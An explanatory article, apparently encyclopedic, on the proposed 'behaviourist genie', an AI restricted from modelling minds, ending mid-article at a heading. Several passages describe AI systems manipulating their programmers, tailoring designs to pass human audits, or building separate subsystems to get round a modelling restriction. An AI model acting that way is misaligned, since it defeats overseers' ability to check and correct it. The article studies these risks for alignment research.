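# Behaviourist genies: AI systems designed not to model minds

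## What a behaviourist genie is

A behaviourist genie is a proposed advanced artificial intelligence that carries out tasks for people but models minds, human or otherwise, only in a limited and approved way. It could surpass every human expert in chemistry and engineering while knowing little more than crude regularities about the people around it. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a short entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts. He was already using it as an example in *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) by December 2015. Early drafts called the machine a "Butlerian genie", after a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* that forbids making a machine in the likeness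 of a human mind. *Behaviorist genie* lists aims and outlines two rough designs but gives no algorithm.

### Optimisers, world models and genies

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or designs for ones that score well by some measure. A route planner, for example, compares thousands of routes and returns the quickest. It cannot test every route by driving it, so it needs a world model, which is whatever part of the system predicts the result of each choice. The planner's world model is a map with travel times. An optimiser with broader abilities would need a broader world model, covering physics, supply chains and, unless something prevents it, people such as lorry drivers and the person who typed the request.

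Today's leading systems learn their world models in training rather than having engineers write them by hand. Engineers first train a large neural network to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers after each wrong guess, and the network comes to carry information about whatever helps it guess. People wrote most of that text, so this can include information about people. Engineers then train the network by reward, strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) names two methods that shape current models in this way: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from people's judgements, and Constitutional AI, where a model judges outputs against written principles. Neither stage includes a step where someone limits how detailed the system's model of people can become. The builders of a behaviourist genie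 would have to set that limit and enforce it.

Yudkowsky took the word "genie" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses it for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can learn across most subjects) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. Bostrom contrasts the genie with the "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital treats both the behaviourist genie and the oracle, which only answers questions, as special cases of the task-following AGI. A behaviourist genie may do much more than an oracle, and Yudkowsky imagines it inventing and deploying nanotechnology.

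A goal is "limited in scope", according to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, if the agent would not keep rating plans as better and better as they used more and more effort. An enchanted broom ordered to make it as certain as possible that a cauldron is full can always do a little more, so it floods the workshop. It could stop if it treated 99.9% certainty as being as good as 99.99%. Every component must be limited in the same way, because a broom with a bounded goal is still partly an open-ended optimiser if one of its subroutines improves memory use "as far as possible". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink, which a badly built machine might carry out by filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

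A genie of any kind has some safety advantages over a sovereign. It can ask its user questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. Its makers have to describe what counts as, say, safely curing cancer, which is hard but probably easier than describing everything that people value. Yudkowsky thought that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The disadvantage is that users control the genie's power for as long as they give it orders, which is a continuing temptation.

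The behaviourist version also depends on a division of labour. A genie's users work out which short-term goals serve their long-term interests, and the genie carries out the goals they choose. Because the genie does not have to forecast what they would decide after long thought, it has at least one fewer reason to model them closely.

### The restriction on models of minds

Arbital describes a behaviourist genie as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". The whitelisted models make up the allowed model class. A whitelist excludes everything it doesn't name, so it rules out ways of modelling people that nobody thought of in advance, which a blacklist would allow.

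An ordinary optimiser searches all the models of human behaviour it could build for the one that predicts what people do with the lowest average error. A behaviourist genie searches only an allowed class of those models. Its lowest error can never be below the optimiser's, and any difference between them is the accuracy lost to the restriction. When it models steel or seawater, the genie searches all available models and loses no accuracy. Yudkowsky includes a loss of accuracy in the general concept, which he calls an epistemic exclusion, in which the restricted class is one that "didn't allow for the maximum possible predictive accuracy".

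He does not list what A contains. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes A only as a narrow class of models of agents that the builders are fairly sure will not be sentient. The obvious candidates are simple statistics, such as the share of drivers who brake at an amber light, the usual range of grip strength in adults, or the average time an operator takes to answer a question.

The name compares the machine to a follower of B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who explained behaviour by its outward causes. Arbital's summary refers to a time when scientists lost prestige by talking about the inner details of the mind. *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, illustrates Skinner's argument with thirst. Advising someone to get an animal to drink by making it thirsty is no help unless they also learn how to do so, for instance by withholding water for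 some hours. Once they know how, they can connect the hours without water directly to the drinking, without mentioning thirst. Skinner's objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". A behaviourist genie would similarly link people's circumstances to their actions, with little or no account of the beliefs and wishes in between.

The comparison with behaviourism is loose, and Yudkowsky himself makes it only "metaphorically". Skinner thought that a science of behaviour could do without inner states, whereas the case for the genie's restriction assumes that a detailed model of people's inner workings would help a machine predict them better, so a capable machine might build one if nothing stopped it. The restriction is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls methodological behaviourism, a theory of how psychologists should conduct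 their science, because it too is a rule of conduct and makes no claim about what minds are. Skinner's work on reinforcement also raises a difficulty for the proposal. One purpose of the restriction is to stop the machine from shaping its makers' behaviour, but Skinner showed how far an experimenter can shape an animal's behaviour with no theory of its mind.

It helps to separate the idea from some neighbours:

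- **A boxed AI** has limited channels to the outside world, perhaps a single text terminal. Nothing about the box limits what the system models, and it could form a very detailed picture of the person at the terminal. A behaviourist genie might have a laboratory and robot arms, and the limit falls on its world model.
- **A narrow AI**, such as a chess program, lacks the capacity to learn about people because it lacks the capacity to learn about nearly anything. A behaviourist genie has wide abilities with one region held back.
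- **An AI that does not know that it exists** has no representation of itself as a thing in the world. It could still model everyone else in full. A behaviourist genie faces its main restriction on other minds, and it needs some representation of its own tools and their effects in order to carry out a task at all.

### Which minds, and for what purpose

The definition covers minds in general, not only those of the machine's users. It includes other AI systems, as well as superintelligences and civilisations so distant that the machine has never observed them. Ordinary reasoning could lead a machine to model even these distant minds. An advanced system will look for explanations of the data it receives, and one possible explanation is that it is running inside a simulation. To weigh that hypothesis, it would have to consider who might build such a simulation and what they would want. Arbital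 gives this as one source of pressure to model alien civilisations in detail. Another is the puzzle of why no aliens are visible.

Some years later, Yudkowsky worked the danger into a story, for which he wrote a list of safety principles. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) announced the list, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints it. In one passage, a machine begins to suspect that hostile aliens have built a box around it and will punish it unless it slants its work to influence its human operators. Several of the other principles should make the threat harmless, but Yudkowsky prefers that the machine never model the aliens, so that it never encounters the threat.

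The restriction applies only partly to the machine itself. Yudkowsky writes that it "possibly" covers the system's own mind, and elsewhere mentions "some types of reflectivity", meaning the system's reasoning about its own reasoning. To plan an upgrade to itself, a machine must model a mind, because it has to predict how the upgraded version would think, but it can check how much memory it has left without doing so. Yudkowsky doesn't say where the limit should fall between these cases.

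On Arbital he breaks the purpose of the design into five aims:

- (a) To avoid mindcrime when modelling humans. Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for moral harm that takes place inside a computation, for example because a model of a person is detailed enough to be a person.
- (b) To avoid modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations.
- (c) To avoid manipulation of the programmers by the machine.
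- (d) To avoid mindcrime in the machine's internal processes. This could happen with no model of a human anywhere. Arbital's example is a component that allocates memory and whose most efficient form turns out to be a complete reflective agent.
- (e) To make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible".

Yudkowsky notes that these are different goals with some overlap, and a single design could easily meet one and miss another. Suppose a machine's only models of people were tables of their past actions. A table is not a person, so aim (a) seems to be met. The tables don't limit how the machine models aliens or what happens in its memory allocator, so (b) and (d) need separate measures. Aim (c) depends on what the tables record, because a model far too simple to be a person might still be good enough to influence one. "Allowed" therefore has to mean at least two things, and a test for sentience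 would settle only one of them.

### Two designs

In Yudkowsky's first design, the machine is cleanly built and may be able to modify itself. It detects internally when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about a mind, and it handles that problem using only the allowed models while the rest of its work continues at full strength. Detection is the hard part, because even ordinary objects can raise questions about someone's intentions. Arbital's example is reading the instructions on a toaster oven, which requires working out what the writer meant. The detector would have to catch such problems in everything that people have partly influenced, which includes much of what is on Earth. It would also have to keep working after the machine modifies itself.

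The second design relies on the kind of system that Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes. Its builders assemble it from algorithms they understand and run it on a very large computing cluster, so its advantage comes from hardware. They watch its processes and the problems it works on, and do not let it redesign itself. Its model classes are already limited because its builders chose them. They could develop its abilities in chemistry and mechanics and leave it with little capacity for modelling people. If human monitors approve each new subject before the machine takes it up, they can reject "strategies for influencing programmers".

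The designers must also stop models of people from forming elsewhere in the system, and Yudkowsky does not think that good intentions will achieve this. He points out that humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it, so they built calculators from materials around them. Similarly, a machine whose way of thinking about people is much worse than the one it would prefer might build a separate system to model them. Monitoring also has practical limits. If the machine tried to open a new area of human modelling once a second, its supervisors would have to check 86,400 requests a day by hand.

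This design also lacks whatever abilities self-improvement would have brought, and nobody knows how large that loss is. Yudkowsky gives this uncertainty as one reason MIRI did not confine itself to such systems. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in his comments on Arbital that the category marks a real distinction. Researchers already use computational tools to design AI, those tools will become stronger, and he saw no clear point at which "self-modification" begins. He thought the proposal amounted to building inefficient systems and coordinating so that no one used better ones. Yudkowsky answered that a network that learns by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does in a sense improve itself, but that its algorithm does not change so much that people stop understanding what is going on.

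That answer is weakest for today's large networks. Their developers know the training procedure exactly but can read only part of what the network has learned. Arbital's description of known-algorithm systems requires both the algorithms and the representations to be mostly known and mostly stable, and the representations of a network that learned from human writing don't meet that requirement. Nobody chose the class of models such a network uses to represent people, so the second design has no existing restriction to start from. The first design is no easier to apply, since it needs a detector that recognises thoughts about minds in those same partly understood representations.

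### What the proposal leaves unsolved

Yudkowsky writes that a behaviourist genie "would still require most of genie theory and corrigibility to be solved". Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. The builders would also still have to specify tasks, keep side effects small and stop the machine from pushing its solutions to extremes. A machine with no model of anyone's mind can misread the order about pink cars as badly as any other machine. Yudkowsky does think it plausible that the restriction would make a safe genie significantly easier to build. He considers it one of few candidates for a limit that adds safety and still leaves a machine able to change the world's situation.

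But he calls the restriction "very severe", because it rules out several obvious ways for a machine to learn what its users want. He says there might be easier kinds of genie, or there might be no model class that is both useful and safe. In the 2022 list, behaviourism is one of more than a dozen principles. The next entry, which warns against building the operators' full values into the machine, accepts that behaviourism ought to prevent blackmail by distant superintelligences, but adds that "maybe your attempt at behaviorism failed". Christiano commented on Arbital that the concept seemed so unlikely to matter that it was not worth attention while more urgent problems remained. He expected nobody to give up so much usefulness for safety, and he did not think the restriction made the problem much easier.

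### An engineer asks for a seal

Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer asks a behaviourist genie for a sealing material that can withstand hot brine for ten years and be moulded with her factory's existing equipment. The genie may model the physical side of the problem without restriction, including the polymer chains, how salt water attacks them and the wear on the mould. It also needs some facts about people, which the allowed class of models can supply. For example, fitters tighten bolts with a force that varies around a known average, and one batch in fifty spends too long in the oven. The genie can use these frequencies to predict what people do without modelling why they do it.

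The machine may hold the engineer's specification, a record of her answers to its questions, and perhaps the fact that she usually replies within a day. It may not hold a model of her rich enough to predict what she hopes to gain from the seal, or which risks would trouble her if she heard of them. If the specification doesn't mention fumes from the moulding process, a human colleague would imagine her reaction and act on it, but the genie has to ask her or fall back on a fixed rule, such as a published exposure limit. Yudkowsky allows an exception: the machine may have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, provided the model is too weak to be used to manipulate them. If this exception covered the engineer, the machine might have a modest model of what she tends to mean by "easy to mould".

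The 2022 list also limits where the machine may use such a model. Under the heading "Domaining", *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* states that a machine working out how to build a molecular manipulator should not reason about its operators at the same time, even with permitted models of them. For the seal, this means the machine searches through polymers without considering the engineer. It can choose a polymer because it resists brine, but not because its data sheet resembles the ones she has signed before.

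A table of how often the engineer has approved past designs, sorted by the style of the accompanying report, is harder to classify. It records only behaviour, so on a plain reading it belongs with the permitted statistics. But it is also what a system would need to pick the style of report most likely to win her approval, whatever the merits of the seal. The definition does not settle the case, because it leaves the contents of the whitelist to whoever builds the machine.

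## When predicting behaviour becomes modelling a mind

The builders of a behaviourist genie would need to tell a prediction of what someone will do from a representation of what she thinks. The engineer's table of past approvals is hard to place because there are several reasonable ways to draw this line, and they disagree. Four criteria cover most of them:

- Subject: does the representation stand for a mental state, such as trust, or for an outward act, such as a signature?
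- Information: how much could someone learn about the person by reading the representation?
- Use: what does the machine do with it? It might use the same figures to schedule deliveries or to choose what to tell people.
- Detail: how finely does it describe the person, and how much of the process behind her behaviour does it reproduce?

The definition on Arbital restricts both subject and detail, since it forbids modelling minds in more detail than the whitelist permits. But restricting only the subject can leave a machine's knowledge of a person unchanged, as a small calculation shows.

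### A trusting or wary supervisor

Suppose a machine sends requests to a supervisor who is equally likely to be trusting or wary. She approves each request with probability 0.9 if she is trusting and 0.3 if she is wary. The machine sees her answers but not her attitude. Before her first answer, the probability of approval is 0.6, the average of the two.

A mentalist design stores b, the probability that the person is trusting. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever attitude makes that answer more likely. Here b starts at 0.5. An approval then has probability 0.6, of which 0.45 comes from the case where she is trusting, so a first approval raises b to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. A refusal has probability 0.4, of which 0.05 comes from that case, so a first refusal lowers b to 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. The chance that she approves the next request is always 0.3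 + 0.6b.

| Answers so far | Chance that she is trusting (b) | Chance that she approves the next request (p) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One approval | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One refusal | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Two approvals | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| One of each | 0.3 | 0.48 |

A behaviourist design stores only p. After an approval it replaces p with 1.2 − 0.27/p, and after a refusal with 0.3 + 0.1(p − 0.3)/(1 − p). Starting from 0.6, these rules produce exactly the right-hand column of the table, though neither includes a variable for trust. Subtracting 0.3 from p and dividing by 0.6 recovers the mental state, so the two designs hold the same information, even though one describes behaviour and the other a mind.

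The machine could work out b from even less information, just a tally of the supervisor's past answers, which is about the simplest statistic a whitelist could allow. The tally is enough because each approval triples the odds that she is trusting and each refusal divides them by seven.

The behaviourist design can also influence her. Suppose a glossy report doubles a wary supervisor's chance of approving, to 0.6, and makes no difference to a trusting one. If p is the chance of approval with a plain report, the chance with a glossy one is 0.45 + 0.5p. Gloss would raise the chance from 0.375 to about 0.64 after one refusal, but only from 0.75 to 0.825 after one approval. The machine could therefore save its glossy reports for when she is probably wary, even though none of its numbers represents wariness.

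### State as a set of predictions

This result has a general version in machine learning. A common way to model a changing system is to assume that it has a hidden state and to keep a probability for each state it might be in. When the machine can also act on the system, the standard model of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The supervisor is a small example with two hidden states.

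Littman, Sutton and Singh's *Predictive Representations of State* describes an alternative that refers only to actions and observations. Its basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions the machine could take together with the observations that might follow. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the machine takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to work out the prediction for every other test.

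They proved that any environment that a finite POMDP can represent has a predictive state representation with no more tests than the POMDP has hidden states. Their proof builds the tests one step at a time. It lists each candidate's probability of success from each hidden state, and keeps the candidate only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists already kept. Each list has one entry per hidden state, so the search cannot keep more tests than there are states. For the supervisor, "she approves" has the list (0.9, 0.3) and "she refuses" has (0.1, 0.7). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the search keeps both and then stops.

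A rule requiring the genie to express all its knowledge of people in observable terms would not by itself make its predictions worse. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) shows that finite models built from observable terms can describe more systems than finite hidden-state models can. It cites a system that can be captured by predictions for three tests, which are possible sequences of actions and observations, but not by any finite hidden-state model. This is possible because the weights in a predictive representation can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model.

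The equivalence has limits, some of which could help a designer. It requires predictions about sequences of events, sometimes long ones. Suppose the supervisor might also be indifferent, approving each request with probability 0.6. A machine that stores only the chance of the next approval can't distinguish a supervisor who is certainly indifferent from one who is equally likely to be trusting or wary, because the chance is 0.6 in both cases. But the chance that she approves two requests in a row is 0.36 if she is certainly indifferent and 0.45 if she is equally likely to be trusting or wary. Limiting the machine to one-step predictions would therefore remove some of its knowledge about her.

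A limit on memory can also make predictions less accurate. Littman and colleagues describe a marker on a row of five positions. One action moves it at random to the left or right. Another resets it to the right-hand end, and produces a signal only if the marker was already there. The chance of a signal depends on the number of random moves since the last reset. That number has no limit, so no record of fixed length is always enough. A genie that kept a record of only its last ten dealings with each person would lose accuracy in a similar way.

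The equivalence also covers only the actions and observations that the builders chose to include. If the supervisor's trust affects whether she keeps backups, a machine whose tests concern only approvals cannot predict whether she keeps them, but one that has learned a general concept of trust from other people might predict this correctly.

The theorem also does not establish that the hidden state is mental. The same numbers would fit if the hidden state were whether the supervisor's office has a lax or a strict policy. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beliefs in feedback* that any joint process can be presented as the behaviour of agents responding to one another. For example, someone could describe the height of the tide and the number of boats leaving a harbour this way. An auditor who finds agent-like structure inside a machine therefore cannot conclude from that alone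 that the machine models a mind.

This ambiguity also affects trained neural networks. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small networks trained only to predict the next symbol stored probabilities over the hidden states of the source, much like b. But Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that for one family of sources they used, such beliefs and the next-symbol predictions are linearly equivalent, as b and p are here. A linear probe, a simple readout fitted to a network's internal activity, therefore cannot show which of the two the network holds. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) also warns that results from artificial sequences need not carry over to natural language.

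### Behavioural words with mental content

The models an AI is allowed to use must be described in some vocabulary, and behavioural vocabulary can hide assumptions about the mind. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) made this objection to Skinner's attempt to explain speech by its outward causes. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's account attributes the remark to subtle properties of the painting. But the viewer might have said that it was tilted, or that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could assign each remark to a different property, but only after hearing it, so the properties can't be used to predict what someone will say. Chomsky concluded that this talk of stimuli "simply disguises a complete retreat to mentalistic psychology".

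A whitelist could fail in the same way. If it allowed statistics about "the properties of reports to which the engineer responds", it would permit "reassuring" and "written by someone she would respect". The machine would need a good model of her to measure either property. The builders would have to list each permitted property explicitly, such as page count and time of delivery.

Chomsky accepted that, without direct evidence from the nervous system, anyone who studies behaviour has only the record of inputs and outputs. But he objected to Skinner's assumption that a simple function connects the two, and expected that predicting a complex organism would require knowledge of its internal structure. The supervisor's update rules illustrate his point on a small scale. They refer only to approvals, but they contain the figures 0.9 and 0.3, which describe how her attitudes work. Limiting the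 complexity of a machine's rules excludes such structure in a way that restricting them to observable terms does not.

Even the word "approves" takes some interpretation. Ned Block, in a passage reproduced in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, observes that the same series of motions can be throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if it has another. Similarly, an engineer's signature on a form is an approval only if she meant it as one, and she may have thought she was signing for a parcel. Unless people label the data before the genie sees them, it has to make some judgement about intentions to compile its permitted tables.

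### Detailed models without mental terms

People usually predict one another's behaviour by assuming that others have beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. As *Dennett’s Ark* in the London Review of Books explains it, we treat an organism, or sometimes even a thermostat, as rational and as having beliefs relevant to its goals, because doing so gives the right predictions.

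A machine with enough computing power might not need the intentional stance to predict behaviour. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reprints a passage in which Dennett answers an objection by Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle, without thinking of brokers or bids. Dennett replied that they would miss a real pattern, because countless different finger movements and sounds can place the same order for shares, and the market responds to them all in the same way.

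The Martian example is a reason not to judge a genie's models by their subject matter. The Martians' model contains no beliefs or wishes, so a ban on representing mental states would allow it. Yet it is about the most detailed model of a person that anyone could build, so if any simulation is detailed enough to be a person, this one is.

Block's best-known thought experiment distinguishes detail about a system's behaviour from detail about its internal processing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still process information differently. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. The number of conversations is finite, though far too large for any real computer to store. Block concluded that the machine would talk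 like an intelligent person without being intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his reasoning, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence.

Suppose the genie had such a table for the engineer, with her reply at every point in every possible hour-long conversation. Looking up an entry involves nothing like her thinking, so on Block's view there is probably nobody in the table to harm. Yet no model could predict her replies better, and to persuade her the genie would only have to search for a conversation that ends in "yes". To prevent mindcrime, the builders should therefore limit how closely the genie's processing resembles a mind, but to prevent manipulation they would have to limit how well it predicts a person's responses to what it might do.

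Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief that also bear on how an auditor should look for a forbidden model. On one, having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on interpretation. If a machine's model of the engineer is like a virus, an auditor can hope to find and remove it, but if it is like style, it may be a pattern in all the machine's predictions about her, with no separate part to delete.

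### The dispute about chimpanzees

Psychologists have argued over the same distinction in animals since David Premack and Guy Woodruff published *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* in 1978. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose the solution, and they took this as evidence that she understood what the person wanted. Sceptics replied that she might just have learned which objects go with which scenes.

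Later experiments tested whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one of them hidden from the dominant by a barrier. The subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. In 2003, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that such experiments could not settle the question. They said a chimpanzee has to work out what a rival sees from something observable, such as which way the rival is facing, and a rule linking that cue directly to the rival's likely behaviour gives the same prediction without any idea of seeing.

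Tomasello, Call and Hare replied that the sceptic needs a new rule for each new experiment, while the single assumption that chimpanzees know what others see explains the results of many experiments. Andrew Whiten had proposed a related test in his 1996 chapter *When Does Smart Behaviour-Reading Become Mind-Reading?* He suggested calling an animal a mind-reader when it combines many cues into one internal variable and uses that variable to make many predictions.

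The psychologist Neal Miller's analysis of thirst shows how such a variable reduces the number of rules needed. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection all make a rat press a bar for water, drink more and tolerate a more bitter taste. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine rules, but linking them all through one variable takes six. With ten causes and ten effects, direct links take 100 rules and links through one variable take 20.

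With Whiten's test, an auditor can check what evidence a variable combines and what acts it predicts, as well as how it is labelled. The supervisor's p combines one kind of evidence and predicts one kind of act, so adding a variable for trust would not simplify the machine's predictions. But if p also fell when she copied a lawyer into her emails, and the machine also used p to predict whether she would leave it running overnight, then p would function as an estimate of her trust, whatever the machine's builders called it.

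Povinelli and Vonk also suggested an experiment that might succeed where the others had failed. A chimpanzee would try on two visors of different colours, one see-through and one opaque, and then meet people wearing them. She would never have watched anyone behave in these visors, so she could only work out from her own experience which person could see. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a version in which great apes learned whether a barrier that looked opaque from a distance was in fact see-through. The apes' gaze suggested that they used this experience to predict where a person behind the barrier would search for an object. The philosopher Robert Lurz had already objected that, in the visor design, the ape might learn only that a visor blocks the line between eyes and objects, and apply a behavioural rule about such lines.

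The dispute is unresolved, but the experiments became more informative as they moved away from familiar cues. An auditor could likewise test a genie in situations where its tables of past behaviour are little help. If its predictions still followed what people believed, the genie would probably contain more than those tables.

### A poker program and a recommender

Modern poker programs must account for what their bets reveal. Suppose a program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets with nine-tenths of its strong hands and three-tenths of its weak ones. An observer who knows this strategy and sees a bet should put the chance of a strong hand at 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for the supervisor's first approval, but now the program is computing someone else's inference about itself. Such calculations are central to ReBeL, a program that Noam Brown and colleagues described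 in 2020. ReBeL works with the probabilities that an observer who knew both players' strategies would assign to each player's hidden cards after seeing the public moves. It learns by playing against itself and needs no model of the particular person it is playing.

ReBeL's calculations ought to be forbidden if judged by subject, because they are about beliefs. Their use also counts against them, because the program chooses its bets partly based on what an opponent could conclude from them. They look harmless if judged by the information they contain, since they hold almost nothing about any actual person and little of the detail that might make a simulation sentient. In two-player Texas hold'em, for example, the probabilities for one player's cards are a list of 1,326 numbers, one for each possible pair.

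A recommender that learns only from clicks gives nearly the opposite results. In one common design, the system keeps a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and adjusts them until combining a user's list with an item's list predicts whether that user clicks on that item. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, and the data record only outward behaviour, so in subject matter the system fits the behaviourist ideal. Yet the numbers may contain a lot of information about users. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that people's Facebook "likes" could predict traits such as political party and sexual orientation well above chance. The recommender also uses what it learns to choose what each person sees next, which gives it an opportunity to manipulate them.

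A builder who judged systems only by the subject of their models would ban the poker program and approve the recommender. That is the wrong way round if the main worry is that a system will manipulate its users. Information and use together are a better guide to the risk of manipulation, and resemblance to a mind's processing is a better guide to the risk of mindcrime. Subject is still needed for distant superintelligences and alien civilisations. The machine has never observed them, so its model may hold no information about any real one, and a limit on information would not stop it from reasoning about them.

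### An amount of human modelling

In 2021 Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed whether AI systems should model people at all (transcript in Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Shah thought that treating human modelling as a yes-or-no question would lead to too many false statements, and suggested a scale from 0 to 10. A system's score would depend mainly on its task. A system doing sales would score higher than one doing physics, even if people supplied the feedback in both cases.

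Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Judging only whether the answer to a physics problem is right need not reveal much about the people giving the feedback, but if they also judge how the system reasoned, it learns something about how they think. Shah accepted this for physics, where he guessed that feedback on the reasoning might multiply the information about humans tenfold, a figure he admitted to making up. For sales or marketing, he thought it might add 1%, because the task already involves so much information about humans.

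Shah gave the scale no units. Garrabrant came closer to a measurement by suggesting a check for mutual information between the system's internals and humans. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. At the start, there is one bit of uncertainty about the supervisor's attitude. Her first answer removes about 0.30 of that bit on average, and her first two answers together remove about 0.49. The mentalist and behaviourist designs score the same, as they should if the purpose is to detect knowledge about her regardless of how it is labelled.

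Garrabrant did not mean mutual information to be the final test, and it would count too many things as modelling a mind. A hard disk full of security footage holds far more information about an office's staff than a tally of approvals does, but it makes no predictions about them. A machine that has learned chemistry shares a lot of information with any chemist's brain because both contain the same facts. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson proposed measuring only the information that remains once physics and other background facts about the universe are taken as given. This would exclude the shared chemistry but still count a record of one chemist's habits.

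Hobson's correction doesn't deal with the poker program. An ideal observer's beliefs follow from the rules of the game and the players' strategies, so once those are given, working out the beliefs adds no information in the ordinary sense. But the program has still reasoned about a mind. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was "already scary, but not as scary" as modelling humans, and Shah said that anyone who took this approach should probably exclude it as well. To measure such reasoning, they would need to count what a machine gains by working out the consequences of facts it already has. Garrabrant suggested that the missing concept might be something like "logical mutual information", and added that nobody had invented it yet.

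## Reasons to keep minds out of the machine's model

Deciding what counts as modelling a mind matters only if limiting such models would make a machine safer. The fullest case that it would is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, urge caution about AGI designs that use human models. By a human model they mean anything that captures how people judge or decide, such as a network that predicts whether someone would say yes or no to a described outcome. They contrast this with what people want on reflection, and their first worry is about the gap between the two. They call for more research on systems without human models, alongside existing work on systems with them, but do not consider their arguments decisive.

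### Audits

Kumar and Garrabrant begin their main argument with developers who want an AGI to design the transit system for a new city. The developers think they have made the system safe but aren't certain, so they first run it in isolation on invented city data and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should trust the system depends partly on whether it used a human model. Without one, it had little means of aiming for the developers' approval, so their approval is good evidence that the designs are sound. If it did use one, the designs may look good partly because the system tailored them to the developers.

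Suppose half of the candidate designs are good, and good ones look good 90% of the time. If bad ones look good 10% of the time, then out of every 100 designs the reviewers pass 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.9. Now suppose the system knows what convinces people, and bad designs look good 60% of the time. The reviewers pass the same 45 good designs but 30 bad ones, and the probability falls to 0.6. It falls further when good designs are scarce to begin with:

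| Share of candidates that are good | Chance that a passing design is good, if bad ones look good 10% of the time | The same, if bad ones look good 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine in the middle column but by only 1.5 in the right-hand column. More reviewers could provide as much evidence if their mistakes were independent, since six passes at 1.5 would together multiply the odds by about 11. But a system that can predict what convinces people in general would probably mislead all six reviewers in the same way.

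The system does not have to intend to fool anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse guide to what the student knows. In his summary of the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah compares human approval to a test set, the examples engineers hold back from training to check what a system has learned. Once the system has trained on those examples, engineers can no longer use them as a check.

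A human model might also make the designs better, because a transport planner benefits from knowing what passengers want. In this example, the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to about 86% for a pass to be as reassuring as it was without the human model. The essay doesn't show that the improvement would be smaller than that. Physical tests, where they exist, also weaken the argument. The pump engineer can soak sample seals in hot brine, and the result doesn't depend on what she finds convincing. But she can't wait ten years to see whether a seal lasts that long, and a city can't try out a whole transit system before building it.

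Even without human models, an audit is not fully independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. Developers who reject a flawed design will try to fix the system that produced it, and they stop when its designs look right to them. Suppose they start with 50 good systems and 50 bad ones, and the first audit passes 45 good and 5 bad. They then work on the other 50 until those pass. If they fix 30 of the 45 rejected bad systems and only hide the flaws in the other 15, they end up with 80 good systems and 20 bad ones. They have more good systems than before, but the probability that a passing system is good has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure towards designs that only look right to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models humans. Developers might revise a system a few dozen times, while a system with a human model could compare millions of designs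 against its prediction of what they will approve.

### Manipulation and design space

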